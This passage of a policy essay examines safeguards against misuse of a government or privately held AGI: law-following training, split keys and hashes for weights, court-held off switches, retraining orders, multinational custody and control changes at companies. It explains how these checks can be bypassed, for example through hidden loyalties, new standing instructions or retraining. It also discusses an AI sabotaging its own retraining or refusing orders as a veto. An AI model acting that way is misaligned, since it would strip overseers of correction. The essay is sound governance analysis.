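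Renewal can become a formality, though, as it has with the army. James Madison warned in a 1790 letter, quoted by Posner and Vermeule, that the approaching expiry of laws would set off "the most violent struggles" between the interests that depended on them. If an AGI ran the tax system and the hospitals when its authorization came up for renewal, Congress could hardly let it lapse, and a president could use the deadline to demand wider powers. A president could also keep the AGI running after its legal authority had ended. Congress would then need someone willing to shut it down, unless engineers had trained it to stop when its authority expired.

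## Rules trained into the AI and locks on its weights

A law against misusing an AGI needs people to enforce it, and a hostile president can replace many of them. Engineers can also build limits into the system itself by training the model to refuse illegal orders, locking its weights so that no one person can change them, and giving outsiders a way to detect changes. These measures still depend on people to write the rules, hold the keys and check for changes.

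### Training the AI to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve the people they work for only within the law. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The article calls an agent without these limits an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

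O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that an official who carries out an illegal order may face prosecution under a later president. The prospect of a new president therefore restrains human officials in a way it doesn't restrain an AI, which has no career or liberty to lose. O'Keefe et al. also expect that government AI will by default obey the president and keep secrets, so it won't leak evidence of abuse as some employees have.

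Suing afterwards may not help either. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prison warden fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but if an AI warden did the same, there might be nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that AI agents pass a test of law-following before they take sensitive government jobs. Congress could also require the government to run its AI on chips that reject uncertified models.

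Working out what "following the law" means well enough to train a model to do it is harder than giving the model legal knowledge, according to Rozenshtein (2025) in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that an OpenAI model had already earned several A+ grades in law school exams by spring 2025. Forethought notes that secretly training a model to serve one person may not be illegal, so the specification should forbid it separately, along with using government AI for party advantage.

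In a government project, the president would appoint the head, who would normally approve the specification. The president's successor could replace the head and order a new specification. Retraining can weaken the old rules even by accident, and Forethought warns that researchers routinely retrain models. The security of trained rules therefore depends on who can change the weights.

### Requiring several people to approve a change

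Forethought recommends requiring permission from several people for access to models without safeguards, and having several people review all the code used in training. Engineers can enforce the access rule by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several people.

Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key among several people so that a set number of them must combine their shares to recover it. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each key-holder receives a different point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to determine the line and find the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. A designer can require k people by replacing the line with a curve of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

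Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people hold shares of the key, any three can unlock the weights for retraining, and each would independently go along with an unlawful order 30% of the time. The chance that at least three agree is about 16%. If the president first replaces two of them with loyalists who are sure to agree, only one of the other three has to go along, and the chance rises to 66%. Requiring all five would lower the chances to 0.2% and 2.7%, but then one stubborn key-holder could block an urgent repair, and one lost share would lock everybody out.

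The power to appoint key-holders therefore matters more than their number. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss most senior executive branch officials who hold shares. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) adds that dismissal is only part of the less studied question of how far a president may direct and control executive officers. If that right is complete, a president could order those officials to use their shares. A federal judge, who serves for life, would be much harder to replace or command.

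If a share belongs to an office, a new appointee inherits it. Dismissal doesn't transfer a share that belongs to a person, but the project still needs a way to issue new shares when people die or retire, and whoever controls that process can eventually control the lock. The lock also protects only encrypted copies of the weights. The data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so its operators need supervision, and anyone with an unencrypted copy elsewhere can bypass the lock.

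### Fingerprinting the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and if the hash function is sound, making an altered file with the same code as the original is practically impossible. Forethought suggests hashing the weights immediately after training, storing the code in several safe places and checking regularly that the weights still match it.

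The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, so the project can safely give it to outsiders. Once members of Congress, a court and an auditor have copies, no successor can change them all. Forethought wants legislators from every major party to receive information about powerful AI systems. Including the fingerprint in that information would make it harder for the president's allies to hide a mismatch.

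But a fingerprint can only reveal a change, not prevent it or show whether it was harmful. Legitimate updates also alter the fingerprint, so outsiders need a record of approved versions. They also need access to the data centre to confirm that the file they checked is the one in use. A president could refuse that access, just as Trump's administration shut the dismissed inspectors general out of their buildings, though the refusal would itself be a warning.

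A matching fingerprint also doesn't rule out tampering. Someone could change how the AGI behaves by giving it new standing instructions, without changing its weights. And if a developer gave the model a secret loyalty before anyone took the first fingerprint, later fingerprints would still match. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to search for hidden objectives, using access to the training data and the model's internal workings.

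### An off switch outside the president's control

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes a more direct check in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argues that fully autonomous weapons and the systems that coordinate them should answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the courts could hold an "off switch", or developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. Doing both is safer because retraining could remove the trained response. Forethought also recommends giving autonomous weapons an off switch that doesn't depend on what a neural network has learned.

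Amodei doesn't say who would appoint the panel. If it sat inside the Pentagon, a new president could probably replace its members. Judges would be harder to dismiss, but courts normally act only when someone brings a case, and a coup might be over before a hearing. Congress would have to decide who could ask for a shutdown and make sure a judge was always available.

One model is America's foreign intelligence surveillance court, whose members the chief justice chooses from sitting federal judges, so the president can't replace them. But the court secretly approved the NSA's phone-records programme for years, which shows that judges may still approve what the president's lawyers ask for even when the president can't replace them.

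An off switch suits weapons better than an AGI that does a government's daily work. A judge might readily ground a fleet of drones but hesitate to stop pension payments. If the switch could disable one department's AI at a time, the judge would have more options.

### A new president orders a retraining

Suppose a president takes office in January 2029 and orders a government AGI project to retrain its system to put presidential orders first. In a similar scenario from Forethought, a popular president demands AI that prioritizes presidential directives and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the president goes ahead and the courts allow it.

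The order could be innocent. The president leads the executive branch, so it is reasonable for the AGI to follow the president over a department secretary. Rozenshtein describes how a president could train a model on their own speeches, executive orders and social media posts, then use it to check every agency's memos against the president's priorities. Rozenshtein finds this alarming but thinks it fits current constitutional doctrine. The order becomes a power grab if "first" also puts the president ahead of statutes and court rulings. Anyone asked to approve the retraining therefore needs to read the new specification as well as the order.

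If the project had adopted most of the safeguards described so far, the president would need all of these people to cooperate, and the AGI as well if it did the engineering.

| Whose cooperation is needed | How they could stop or expose the order | How the president could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the project | Refuse, or resign publicly | Appoint an acting head |
| Government lawyers | Advise in writing that it is illegal | Ask other lawyers |
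| Oversight board | Withhold approval | Dismiss members and appoint others |
| Key-holders | Keep the weights locked | Replace those in the executive branch |
| Engineers and code reviewers | Refuse, or alert Congress | Give the work to others or to AI |
| The existing AGI | Refuse to help, and alert outsiders | Use people or another model |
| Independent testers | Fail the retrained model | Change the testers or the pass mark |
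| Agencies and military commanders | Refuse to install it | Dismiss them |

Courts could order a halt at any stage if someone with the right to sue learned of the plan. Outsiders with the fingerprint could discover the change later if they could still check the system.

Whether the oversight board must consent to retraining depends on how Congress words the board's powers. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board approve new models and wider permissions, but a president's lawyers could argue that retraining an existing model is neither. Congress could close that gap by requiring the board's approval for any change to the weights or specification of a deployed system.

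The project's internal warnings could also reach the wrong people. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, they go to audit and risk teams and to officials, some of whom may answer to the president. Technical staff can dissent through a separate channel, using a representative who protects their anonymity, and complaints made this way must be resolved as well as recorded. These arrangements would help most if the audit team could report directly to Congress.

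Refusals can matter even when the president gets around them. On 20 October 1973, Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. But the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. An order to retrain the AI could provoke a similar outcry, but only if people learned of it before the president could use the retrained AI to suppress them.

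AI could replace the engineers in this process, so Forethought recommends that separate human teams keep control of different stages of development even after AI can do all the work. Developers can also train the existing AGI to refuse to help remove its own legal limits. They shouldn't train it to sabotage the retraining, though, because a model that did so could also stop engineers from fixing a fault.

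### When the president and the courts disagree

A law-following AI has the most trouble when the law is in dispute. When Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, statute and precedent still required cause to remove a commissioner. Suppose an AGI had been running the agency's computers and Trump had told it to cancel her access. It would have refused if it applied the law as it stood, but complied if it correctly predicted how the Supreme Court would rule 15 months later. Refusing would have stopped an elected president from using a power that the Court now says the Constitution gives the office.

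Forethought considers several ways for an AI to settle such questions. The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, but that person might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text. It could predict the judgment of a court or committee, but if it always deferred to that body, the members could stage a coup. It could rely on its own reading, but might then accept a loophole no one anticipated. Forethought prefers to have the AI predict what a committee would say in good faith, though it admits this is less well defined. Its firmest advice is to test models on an enormous number of strange and controversial cases before deploying them.

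O'Keefe and colleagues also see some appeal in having the AI predict what a court would decide. They would not let it count on bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which answers to the president, often issues the deciding opinion on those rules. The article leaves open whether Congress could constitutionally require the government to use AI that sometimes rejects the president's interpretation of the law.

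An AI's prediction of how a higher court will rule is also a poor guide once a lower court has ruled. A conscientious official obeys a court order even if they expect a higher court to overturn it, and an AI could do the same until a higher court suspended the order. This rule would protect against a president who ignored the courts, but it might allow a single judge to redirect every AI in the government. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

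Where no court has ruled, the AGI could carry out disputed orders that a court could later undo and delay those that a court couldn't. It might pause a grant, for example, but refuse to destroy ballots or fire on a crowd. Many orders can be only partly undone. Restoring an inspector's login takes minutes, but the inspector can't go back and observe what happened while it was disabled. The AGI should treat an order to retrain it as hard to undo, even if the project keeps the old weights, because the president could use the retrained system to resist a court order to restore them.

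Even a loyal and lawful government might find a very strict AI hard to work with. The workshop proceedings note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Developers would also have to decide whether the AI should interpret a statute by its text or its purpose, and their choice would apply across the whole government. A new administration could fairly object if its predecessor had made that choice for it.

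### Whether the AI should have moral limits of its own

An AI that follows the law offers little protection if a compliant legislature changes the law or secret legal opinions stretch it as far as they did for the NSA. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI should therefore have its own robust sense of right and wrong. Besides the East German border guards, Patel cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose equipment reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the warning false and broke protocol by not passing it on, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

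Some developers already train models to refuse on moral grounds. The law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, under which Claude must refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. Under a hostile president, a model that followed this rule might refuse an order that government lawyers had declared legal.

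One obvious objection is that no voter chose the people who wrote the rule. Patel accepts this difficulty, writing that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people, several Claude models and many other contributors as authors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, and complains that it doesn't address who is in charge of changing it. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law as a guide partly because legislatures and courts have more legitimacy than a few developers.

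Patel's answer, which he credits to Amodei, is for companies to compete by writing different constitutions and for users to choose the ones they like. That could work for someone choosing a personal assistant, but when the state is the user, a hostile president could choose the most obedient model. Patel also fears that a government might use vague safety rules to ban models that refuse its orders.

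An AGI's refusals give the company that wrote its rules more power when people can no longer do the work themselves. If the AGI refuses to draft an order and human officials draft it instead, the refusal only delays the government. If those officials are gone, the refusal works as a veto, and a company's moral views could block an elected leader's popular and lawful policy. This is a good reason to keep the moral limits narrow, covering acts such as cancelling an election or attacking peaceful protesters, and to let the law govern the rest. Congress could write those limits into the statute that authorizes the AGI, which would answer much of the objection that an unelected company chose them.

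### How hard the safeguards are to remove

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but says that some, such as "technically enforced terms of service and government oversight", cannot be removed unilaterally. This is partly true. If a company runs the model on its own servers, a government can't change the terms alone, though it can threaten the company. If the government owns the AGI and holds the weights, there may be no outside supplier to enforce terms.

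The term "government oversight" is too broad, because a president can dismiss inspectors and most commissioners but not judges or members of Congress. The claim therefore holds best for safeguards that someone outside the executive branch controls, such as fingerprints already in legislators' hands or an off switch held by a court. Even these need either access to the data centre or equipment that works without the president's cooperation.

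Forethought also argues that safeguards are politically harder to remove when they are well justified and barely slow the work. A president who wants to drop such a rule can't easily claim that it hurts productivity, so the real motive is more likely to show. That may discourage a president who cares about appearances, but it will do less to stop one who is prepared to defy the courts. A president could also keep the removal secret from everyone who might object.

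Forethought's strongest argument is that many leaders may seize power only if an easy opportunity arises. Suppose half of all hostile leaders are opportunists, and the safeguards stop 80% of them but only 20% of the determined leaders. The safeguards would then fail against 50% of hostile leaders overall (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). If the chance that a hostile leader holds office is 10% per term, as assumed earlier, the five-term risk would fall from 41% with no working safeguards to 23%. These shares are guesses, but the example shows why a safeguard that usually fails against a determined president may still be worth having.

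## Dividing custody between institutions and countries

A lock with several key-holders protects an AGI only if the president can't appoint or command most of them. One way to ensure this is to divide custody among the legislature, the courts and regional governments, or among several countries, so that no single office inherits the whole system.

### Division inside one country

The United States tried a mild version of divided custody with the atomic bomb. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave all the country's atomic weapons and fissile material to a civilian commission. Its five members served staggered terms, and the president could remove them only for cause. But the act also let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces without a new vote in Congress. Harry Truman began doing so in 1951, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the arsenal.

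Congress could leave such a clause out of an AGI law, but the Supreme Court might reject a stronger division. In 1983 the Court ruled that Congress can't give itself a veto over executive decisions, so congressional leaders might not be allowed to hold a share of the key. State governors would be more independent, since voters elect them separately and both parties usually hold many governorships. But in 1997 the Court struck down a law that made local police check the backgrounds of gun buyers, partly because the president had no control over those officers. The same reasoning could rule out governors as key-holders. Judges face fewer constitutional obstacles, though they rarely manage government operations.

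Other constitutions allow custody to be divided further. Germany's state governments run most of the country's police and vote on many federal laws through the upper house, so they could plausibly hold a real share of custody over an AGI. Even there, every key-holder would live in the same country and depend on the same army for protection. A leader with the army's support could ignore them all, which is the main reason to include foreign governments.

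### A project run by several democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which AI improves so fast that the first AGI project governs the world in practice, and its board decides whom the AI obeys. Forethought argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for several democracies to run the project together, because if one government turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought holds these views weakly and doesn't claim that a joint project is the best choice overall.

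Forethought argues for admitting only democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give a worldwide body so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

Each country would have a fixed number of votes, because if votes followed population, a country could gain control by rapidly creating digital citizens. But if every country had one vote, each of about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

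Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a detailed plan. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later investors could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, while major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

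A hostile US president would therefore inherit control of every ordinary decision. These include choosing the project's head and deciding who may use an unreleased model inside the project, because the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* does not list them as major decisions. The major decisions include limits on the model specification, deployment and the release of weights. They also include enforcement of the treaty, so a president with 52% of the votes could veto any attempt to enforce it against the United States.

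The two-thirds rule may also be weaker than it looks, because companies could buy shares but couldn't vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the reserved 10% carried no votes, the United States would cast 52 of the 67 remaining votes, or 78%. It could then reach two-thirds alone, unless the treaty counted non-voting shares in the total. The only other check would be that six of the nine founders must consent.

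These terms would be temporary. The founders would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. If AGI arrived in late 2027, the deadline would fall in late 2032, during the term of whoever wins the 2028 US election. Forethought doesn't explain what would happen if the founders missed it.

### How Intelsat's members renegotiated

The plan borrows its temporary terms from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the network alone but wanted partners because it hoped to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and because foreign countries had to build or permit the ground stations.

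The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over certain matters, such as budgets or launches, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5%.

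The allies accepted American control because the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later. Talks opened in Washington in February 1969 and stalled over rival proposals until Japan and Australia suggested a compromise in 1970. The members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The agreement capped the American share of votes at 40% and took management of the network away from Comsat, the American company that had run it from the start.

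Lyndon Johnson's administration made that promise, and Richard Nixon's kept it, despite the change of party. This is evidence that an international commitment can outlive the leader who made it. But Nixon gave up fairly little by keeping the promise, because the armed forces had their own satellites and American officials had always expected their technical lead to shrink. An AGI could instead increase its owner's lead, and Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to give up control. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the agreement once one member had an overwhelming advantage.

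### What happened to the Quebec Agreement

The atomic bomb is a harder test. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill pooled their countries' work on it. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they added that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it.

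Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Churchill lost office that July. The consent rule survived Roosevelt's death, since Britain formally approved the bomb's use against Japan three months after Truman became president. The 1944 promise did much worse. The historian Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about it.

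In November 1945 Truman and Britain's new prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Attlee later asked for information to help Britain build its own atomic plants, Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* by the State Department official Arneson.

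The 1946 act then ended most sharing. It banned exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. People who passed on restricted data to help a foreign country could go to prison for 20 years. The act made an exception for treaties approved by the Senate and for later agreements approved by Congress, but the Quebec Agreement was neither. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists two signatures and no ratification. Congress passed the act without knowing about the agreement, which it learned of only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

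When senators found out, they objected to the clause giving Britain a say over the American bomb. *Memorandum of Conversation*, Defense Secretary Forrestal's record of a November 1947 meeting, lists "scrapping" the clause among the State Department's aims. Senator Arthur Vandenberg was ready to attach conditions to economic aid for Britain if the talks failed. Britain gave up the clause in January 1948.

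Attlee tried again in December 1950. Truman told him he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but refused to put this in writing, saying that would not make a man's word any better. *Memorandum for the Record* (Jessup, 1950) preserved the conversation in a single secret copy. American officials then persuaded the British to delete the promise from the minutes the two governments exchanged.

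Britain lost its veto within five years of the agreement's signing, even though Truman was not a hostile successor. A hostile president would presumably feel even less bound. However, the promise was unusually weak because it was secret and Congress had never approved it. A public treaty approved by the Senate would have qualified for the exception in the 1946 act. But presidents have withdrawn from ratified treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did with a missile-defence treaty in 2002, so a treaty would not have been completely safe either.

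Uranium gave Britain more leverage than the promises did. Brown explains that Britain was receiving half the ore from the Belgian Congo while the American programme was running short. In 1948, Britain gave up much of this ore in return for limited technical information, which left it with little to bargain with. Full cooperation returned only in 1958, after Britain had built its own bombs and the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Washington. Partners in an AGI project would be wise to keep control of something the host country needs.

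### Three governments with a 10% risk each

Suppose three governments share an AGI equally and any two of them can decide how to use it. If each has an independent 10% chance of hostile leadership, the chance that at least two are hostile at once is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Suppose three countries share custody of an AGI, any two of them can control it together, and each independently has a 10% chance of having a hostile leader. The chance that exactly two leaders are hostile is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are hostile is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The total risk is therefore 2.8%, compared with 10% if one government held the AGI alone, so sharing custody cuts the risk by almost three-quarters.

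But governments' risks are not independent, because a recession, a war or a popular movement can affect several democracies at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a bad period in which each government's risk is 30%, and the risk is 5% otherwise. The average risk for each government is still 10%, but the chance that at least two are hostile rises to 4.9%. The table also shows a rarer but more severe decline, a 10% chance of a period in which each government's risk is 55%.

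| Invented case | At least one hostile | At least two hostile | All three hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Moderate shared decline | 25% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| Severe shared decline | 22% | 6.4% | 1.7% |
| All three always change together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Requiring all three governments to agree gives the most protection against misuse, but even with independent risks there is a 27% chance that a hostile government could block an urgent repair. The two-out-of-three rule avoids this problem but has a higher risk of misuse. Even under severe shared decline, it carries less risk than leaving the AGI with one government.

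Forethought's plan divides power unequally, which changes the risks. A hostile US president could win ordinary votes alone, so the risk for those decisions remains 10%. For major decisions, the president would also need the votes of five of the other eight founders. If each founder independently has a 10% chance of having a hostile leader, and only hostile leaders would side with the president, the chance of a hostile president winning a major vote is about one in 23,000. That figure greatly understates the risk, because a president could also win votes from law-abiding allies by threatening to withdraw military protection or raise tariffs.

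### The country that hosts the data centres

The country that hosts the data centres can send soldiers to seize them, whatever the treaty requires and however the members vote. Forethought's plan would put half the project's computing power in the United States.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, addressed the same problem. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's dangerous atomic plants, but conceded that United Nations guards at them could be "little more than a token" against the host country's army. The plan's main protection was to build similar plants in several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others wouldn't be at a disadvantage. A seizure would also be "a clear signal of warlike intent", and the country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons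 to affect a war.

Other countries would get much less warning with an AGI. If the captured data centre held a working model, the host could start using it the same day. Data centres elsewhere would still help, because the other members would not have to face the host's AGI without one of their own. But each site that runs the model needs a complete copy of the weights, so every new site adds a government that could seize one.

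Training is easier to divide than everyday use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers splitting a training run that needs 100,000 advanced chips among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. According to the paper, such methods would probably be feasible, with an illustrative cost increase of 30%. The paper discusses them as a way for countries to hide forbidden training, but a joint project could also use them to prevent any one host from having everything needed for the training.

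A site abroad may also be less independent than it appears. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and Nie, 2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that building a data centre locally doesn't guarantee national control if a foreign company operates it. If an American company ran the project's data centre in Germany, a US president might be able to give it orders through American law.

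Splitting the key to the weights among the founding members, as Forethought suggests, wouldn't protect a copy that was already running when soldiers arrived. A host country with half the project's chips and many of its engineers could also try to train a replacement. That might take months, but it wouldn't require anyone else's key.

Forethought's plan would therefore give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. A simple remote switch might fail, because the host could cut the cable before anyone used the switch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a better method, in which chips need regular signed approval from an outside party and slow down or stop without it, so cutting the cable would also slow or stop them. The paper also describes chips that will not start a large training run until every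 party has approved it. Both features need more research before manufacturers can put them into the most advanced chips.

These switches would also create risks. If each of nine leaders could stop the AGI alone, and each had an independent 10% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one was hostile would be 61%. A hostile leader couldn't use the AGI to take power, but could threaten to stop it and disrupt the hospitals and tax offices that depended on it. Forethought also doubts that the United States would accept the switches. Its alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would limit the damage any one leader could do, but the host would still have the rest of the chips.

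Allies could also threaten to cut off new chips. According to the same 2025 paper, much of the supply chain is in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A president who seized the data centres would keep the chips already inside them, so an embargo would take effect slowly. It would be more useful against a leader who needed to replace or expand the system over several years than against one who needed it for a few weeks around an election.

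Control over chips can also help the wrong government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that remote shutdown and location locks concentrate power in the few countries that produce chips, chiefly the United States. If American companies designed the locks and held the signing keys, a hostile US president might be able to turn off the allies' half of the project and keep the American half running. The allies would need their own keys and a way to inspect the chips before installing them.

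### Speed, secrecy and deadlock

Shared custody would probably slow the project down. Forethought warns that extra bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or lead to mistakes serious enough for the AI to escape control. The F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies, is notorious for delays and rising costs. A delay of a year or two might be acceptable for an aircraft, but in an AGI project it could give a rival country time to build its own AGI with no outside checks.

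More partners also mean more people who could leak the weights. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had joined the wartime bomb project from Britain, confessed in 1950 to passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. His exposure ended what little hope remained of a joint British and American programme. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at Britain's embassy in Washington, was also a Soviet spy. American members of the project spied too, so a purely national project would not have stayed secret either. Forethought would limit this risk by starting mainly with countries that already share intelligence.

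Deadlock is easier to reduce because the treaty can set different voting thresholds for different decisions. Intelsat's rules lowered the threshold after 60 days so that its European members could not block a budget forever, but that is a long time to wait when an AI is malfunctioning. The founders could let a small minority order a short pause but require a large majority's approval to retrain the model or give it new powers. A hostile government could still call repeated pauses, so the treaty would need to limit how often each member could call one.

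These costs are one reason Forethought prefers a joint project only tentatively. The plan's author has become more hesitant since first writing it, because he now thinks AI progress is more likely to be gradual and ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe. The plan would also ban unapproved frontier training elsewhere, so a leader who seized the project would face fewer capable rivals than in a competitive industry.

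No group of governments was close to adopting such a plan in late 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could inspect an AGI without having custody of it.

European countries have also agreed to build a frontier laboratory with private companies. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected opening in the second quarter of 2027. The funding is far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest computing clusters may cost. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep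 some control over their technology. Britain's experience with nuclear weapons supports funding such a laboratory even if it stays behind, because the United States resumed full nuclear cooperation with Britain only once Britain had its own weapons.

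## How control of a private AI company changes hands

If a private company held AGI, control would not pass to a new leader when the government changed, but the company could still come under the control of someone worse. This could happen at any time, and the public would have no vote on it. The case for private ownership therefore depends partly on how often companies change hands and how many of their safeguards remain in place when they do.

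### Six ways control can pass

Someone who buys most of a company's voting shares can replace the directors and, through them, the chief executive. Issuing new voting shares can also shift control, though more slowly. A founder who holds 60 of a company's 100 voting shares loses the majority once the company has issued 20 more to other investors.

Directors can also dismiss a chief executive without any shares changing hands. If a founder who is chief executive dies, the board appoints a replacement, but the founder's shares normally go to the heirs. When Samsung's chairman Lee Kun-hee died in October 2020, his family inherited his shares and his son Lee Jae-yong kept control of the group.

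Bankruptcy can move shares too. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had owned roughly 8% of Anthropic, and its administrators sold the stake to institutional investors in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Those shares carried no votes, so the sale did not change who controlled Anthropic. The bankruptcy of an AI company itself would be more serious, because a court could let a buyer acquire the model weights without being bound by the company's charter. In 2025 the genetic-testing firm 23andMe went bankrupt while holding data on about 15 million people. The data was auctioned with the rest of the business, and a nonprofit run by the firm's co-founder outbid a drug company for it.

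| How control passes | Safeguards that usually survive | Safeguards most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the company | Laws, regulators' orders and contracts | Company policies, key staff and often the charter |
| Share issue | All of them at first | Whatever a new majority can vote to change |
| Boardroom removal | The charter and shareholders' voting rights | Policies the old chief executive supported |
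| Founder's death or departure | The charter, except for rights that end with the founder | Informal promises |
| Inheritance | The charter and contracts | Anything that relied on the founder's judgment |
| Bankruptcy | Laws and some licence terms | The board, company policies and many contracts |

As with a change of president, the rules trained into the model last until someone orders a retraining.

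### The sale of Twitter

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is an example of a new owner reversing a company's policies. On 14 April Musk offered $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion in total. The next day the board adopted a "poison pill", which would have let other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if anyone acquired 15% of the company without its approval. Ten days later the board accepted the offer. The price was 38% above the market price before Musk disclosed his stake, and the directors had a duty to their shareholders. When Musk tried to back out in July, the board sued to force him to complete the purchase.

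The offer took six months to complete. Musk took over on 27 October, fired the chief executive the same day and became the only director. About half of the 7,500 employees lost their jobs in early November. Twitter also reversed two policies within four weeks of the takeover. On 19 November Musk restored the account of Donald Trump, whom the previous management had banned permanently in January 2021, and four days later Twitter stopped enforcing its policy against false claims about Covid-19.

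One safeguard that did outlast the sale was a Federal Trade Commission order, which came from a privacy case Twitter had settled in May 2022 and still bound the company under Musk. The commission later reported that Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to internal systems, but that long-serving security employees had limited the access. A public body had imposed the order and some remaining staff took it seriously, and it survived better than the rules the company had written for itself.

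Musk's AI company xAI bought Twitter, by then called X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled all three companies, so he kept control of X even though its legal owner changed.

### OpenAI's board crisis and restructuring

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, so nobody could buy the company the way Musk bought Twitter. That board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was on his way back four days after his dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board.

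An independent review found that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 because of a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety, though people often describe the episode as a defeat for AI safety. It is still a warning about boards, because the directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the removal last once the staff and the main investor opposed it. The employees' leverage helped a chief executive in that case but could restrain a worse one, and an AGI that could do their work would take much of it away.

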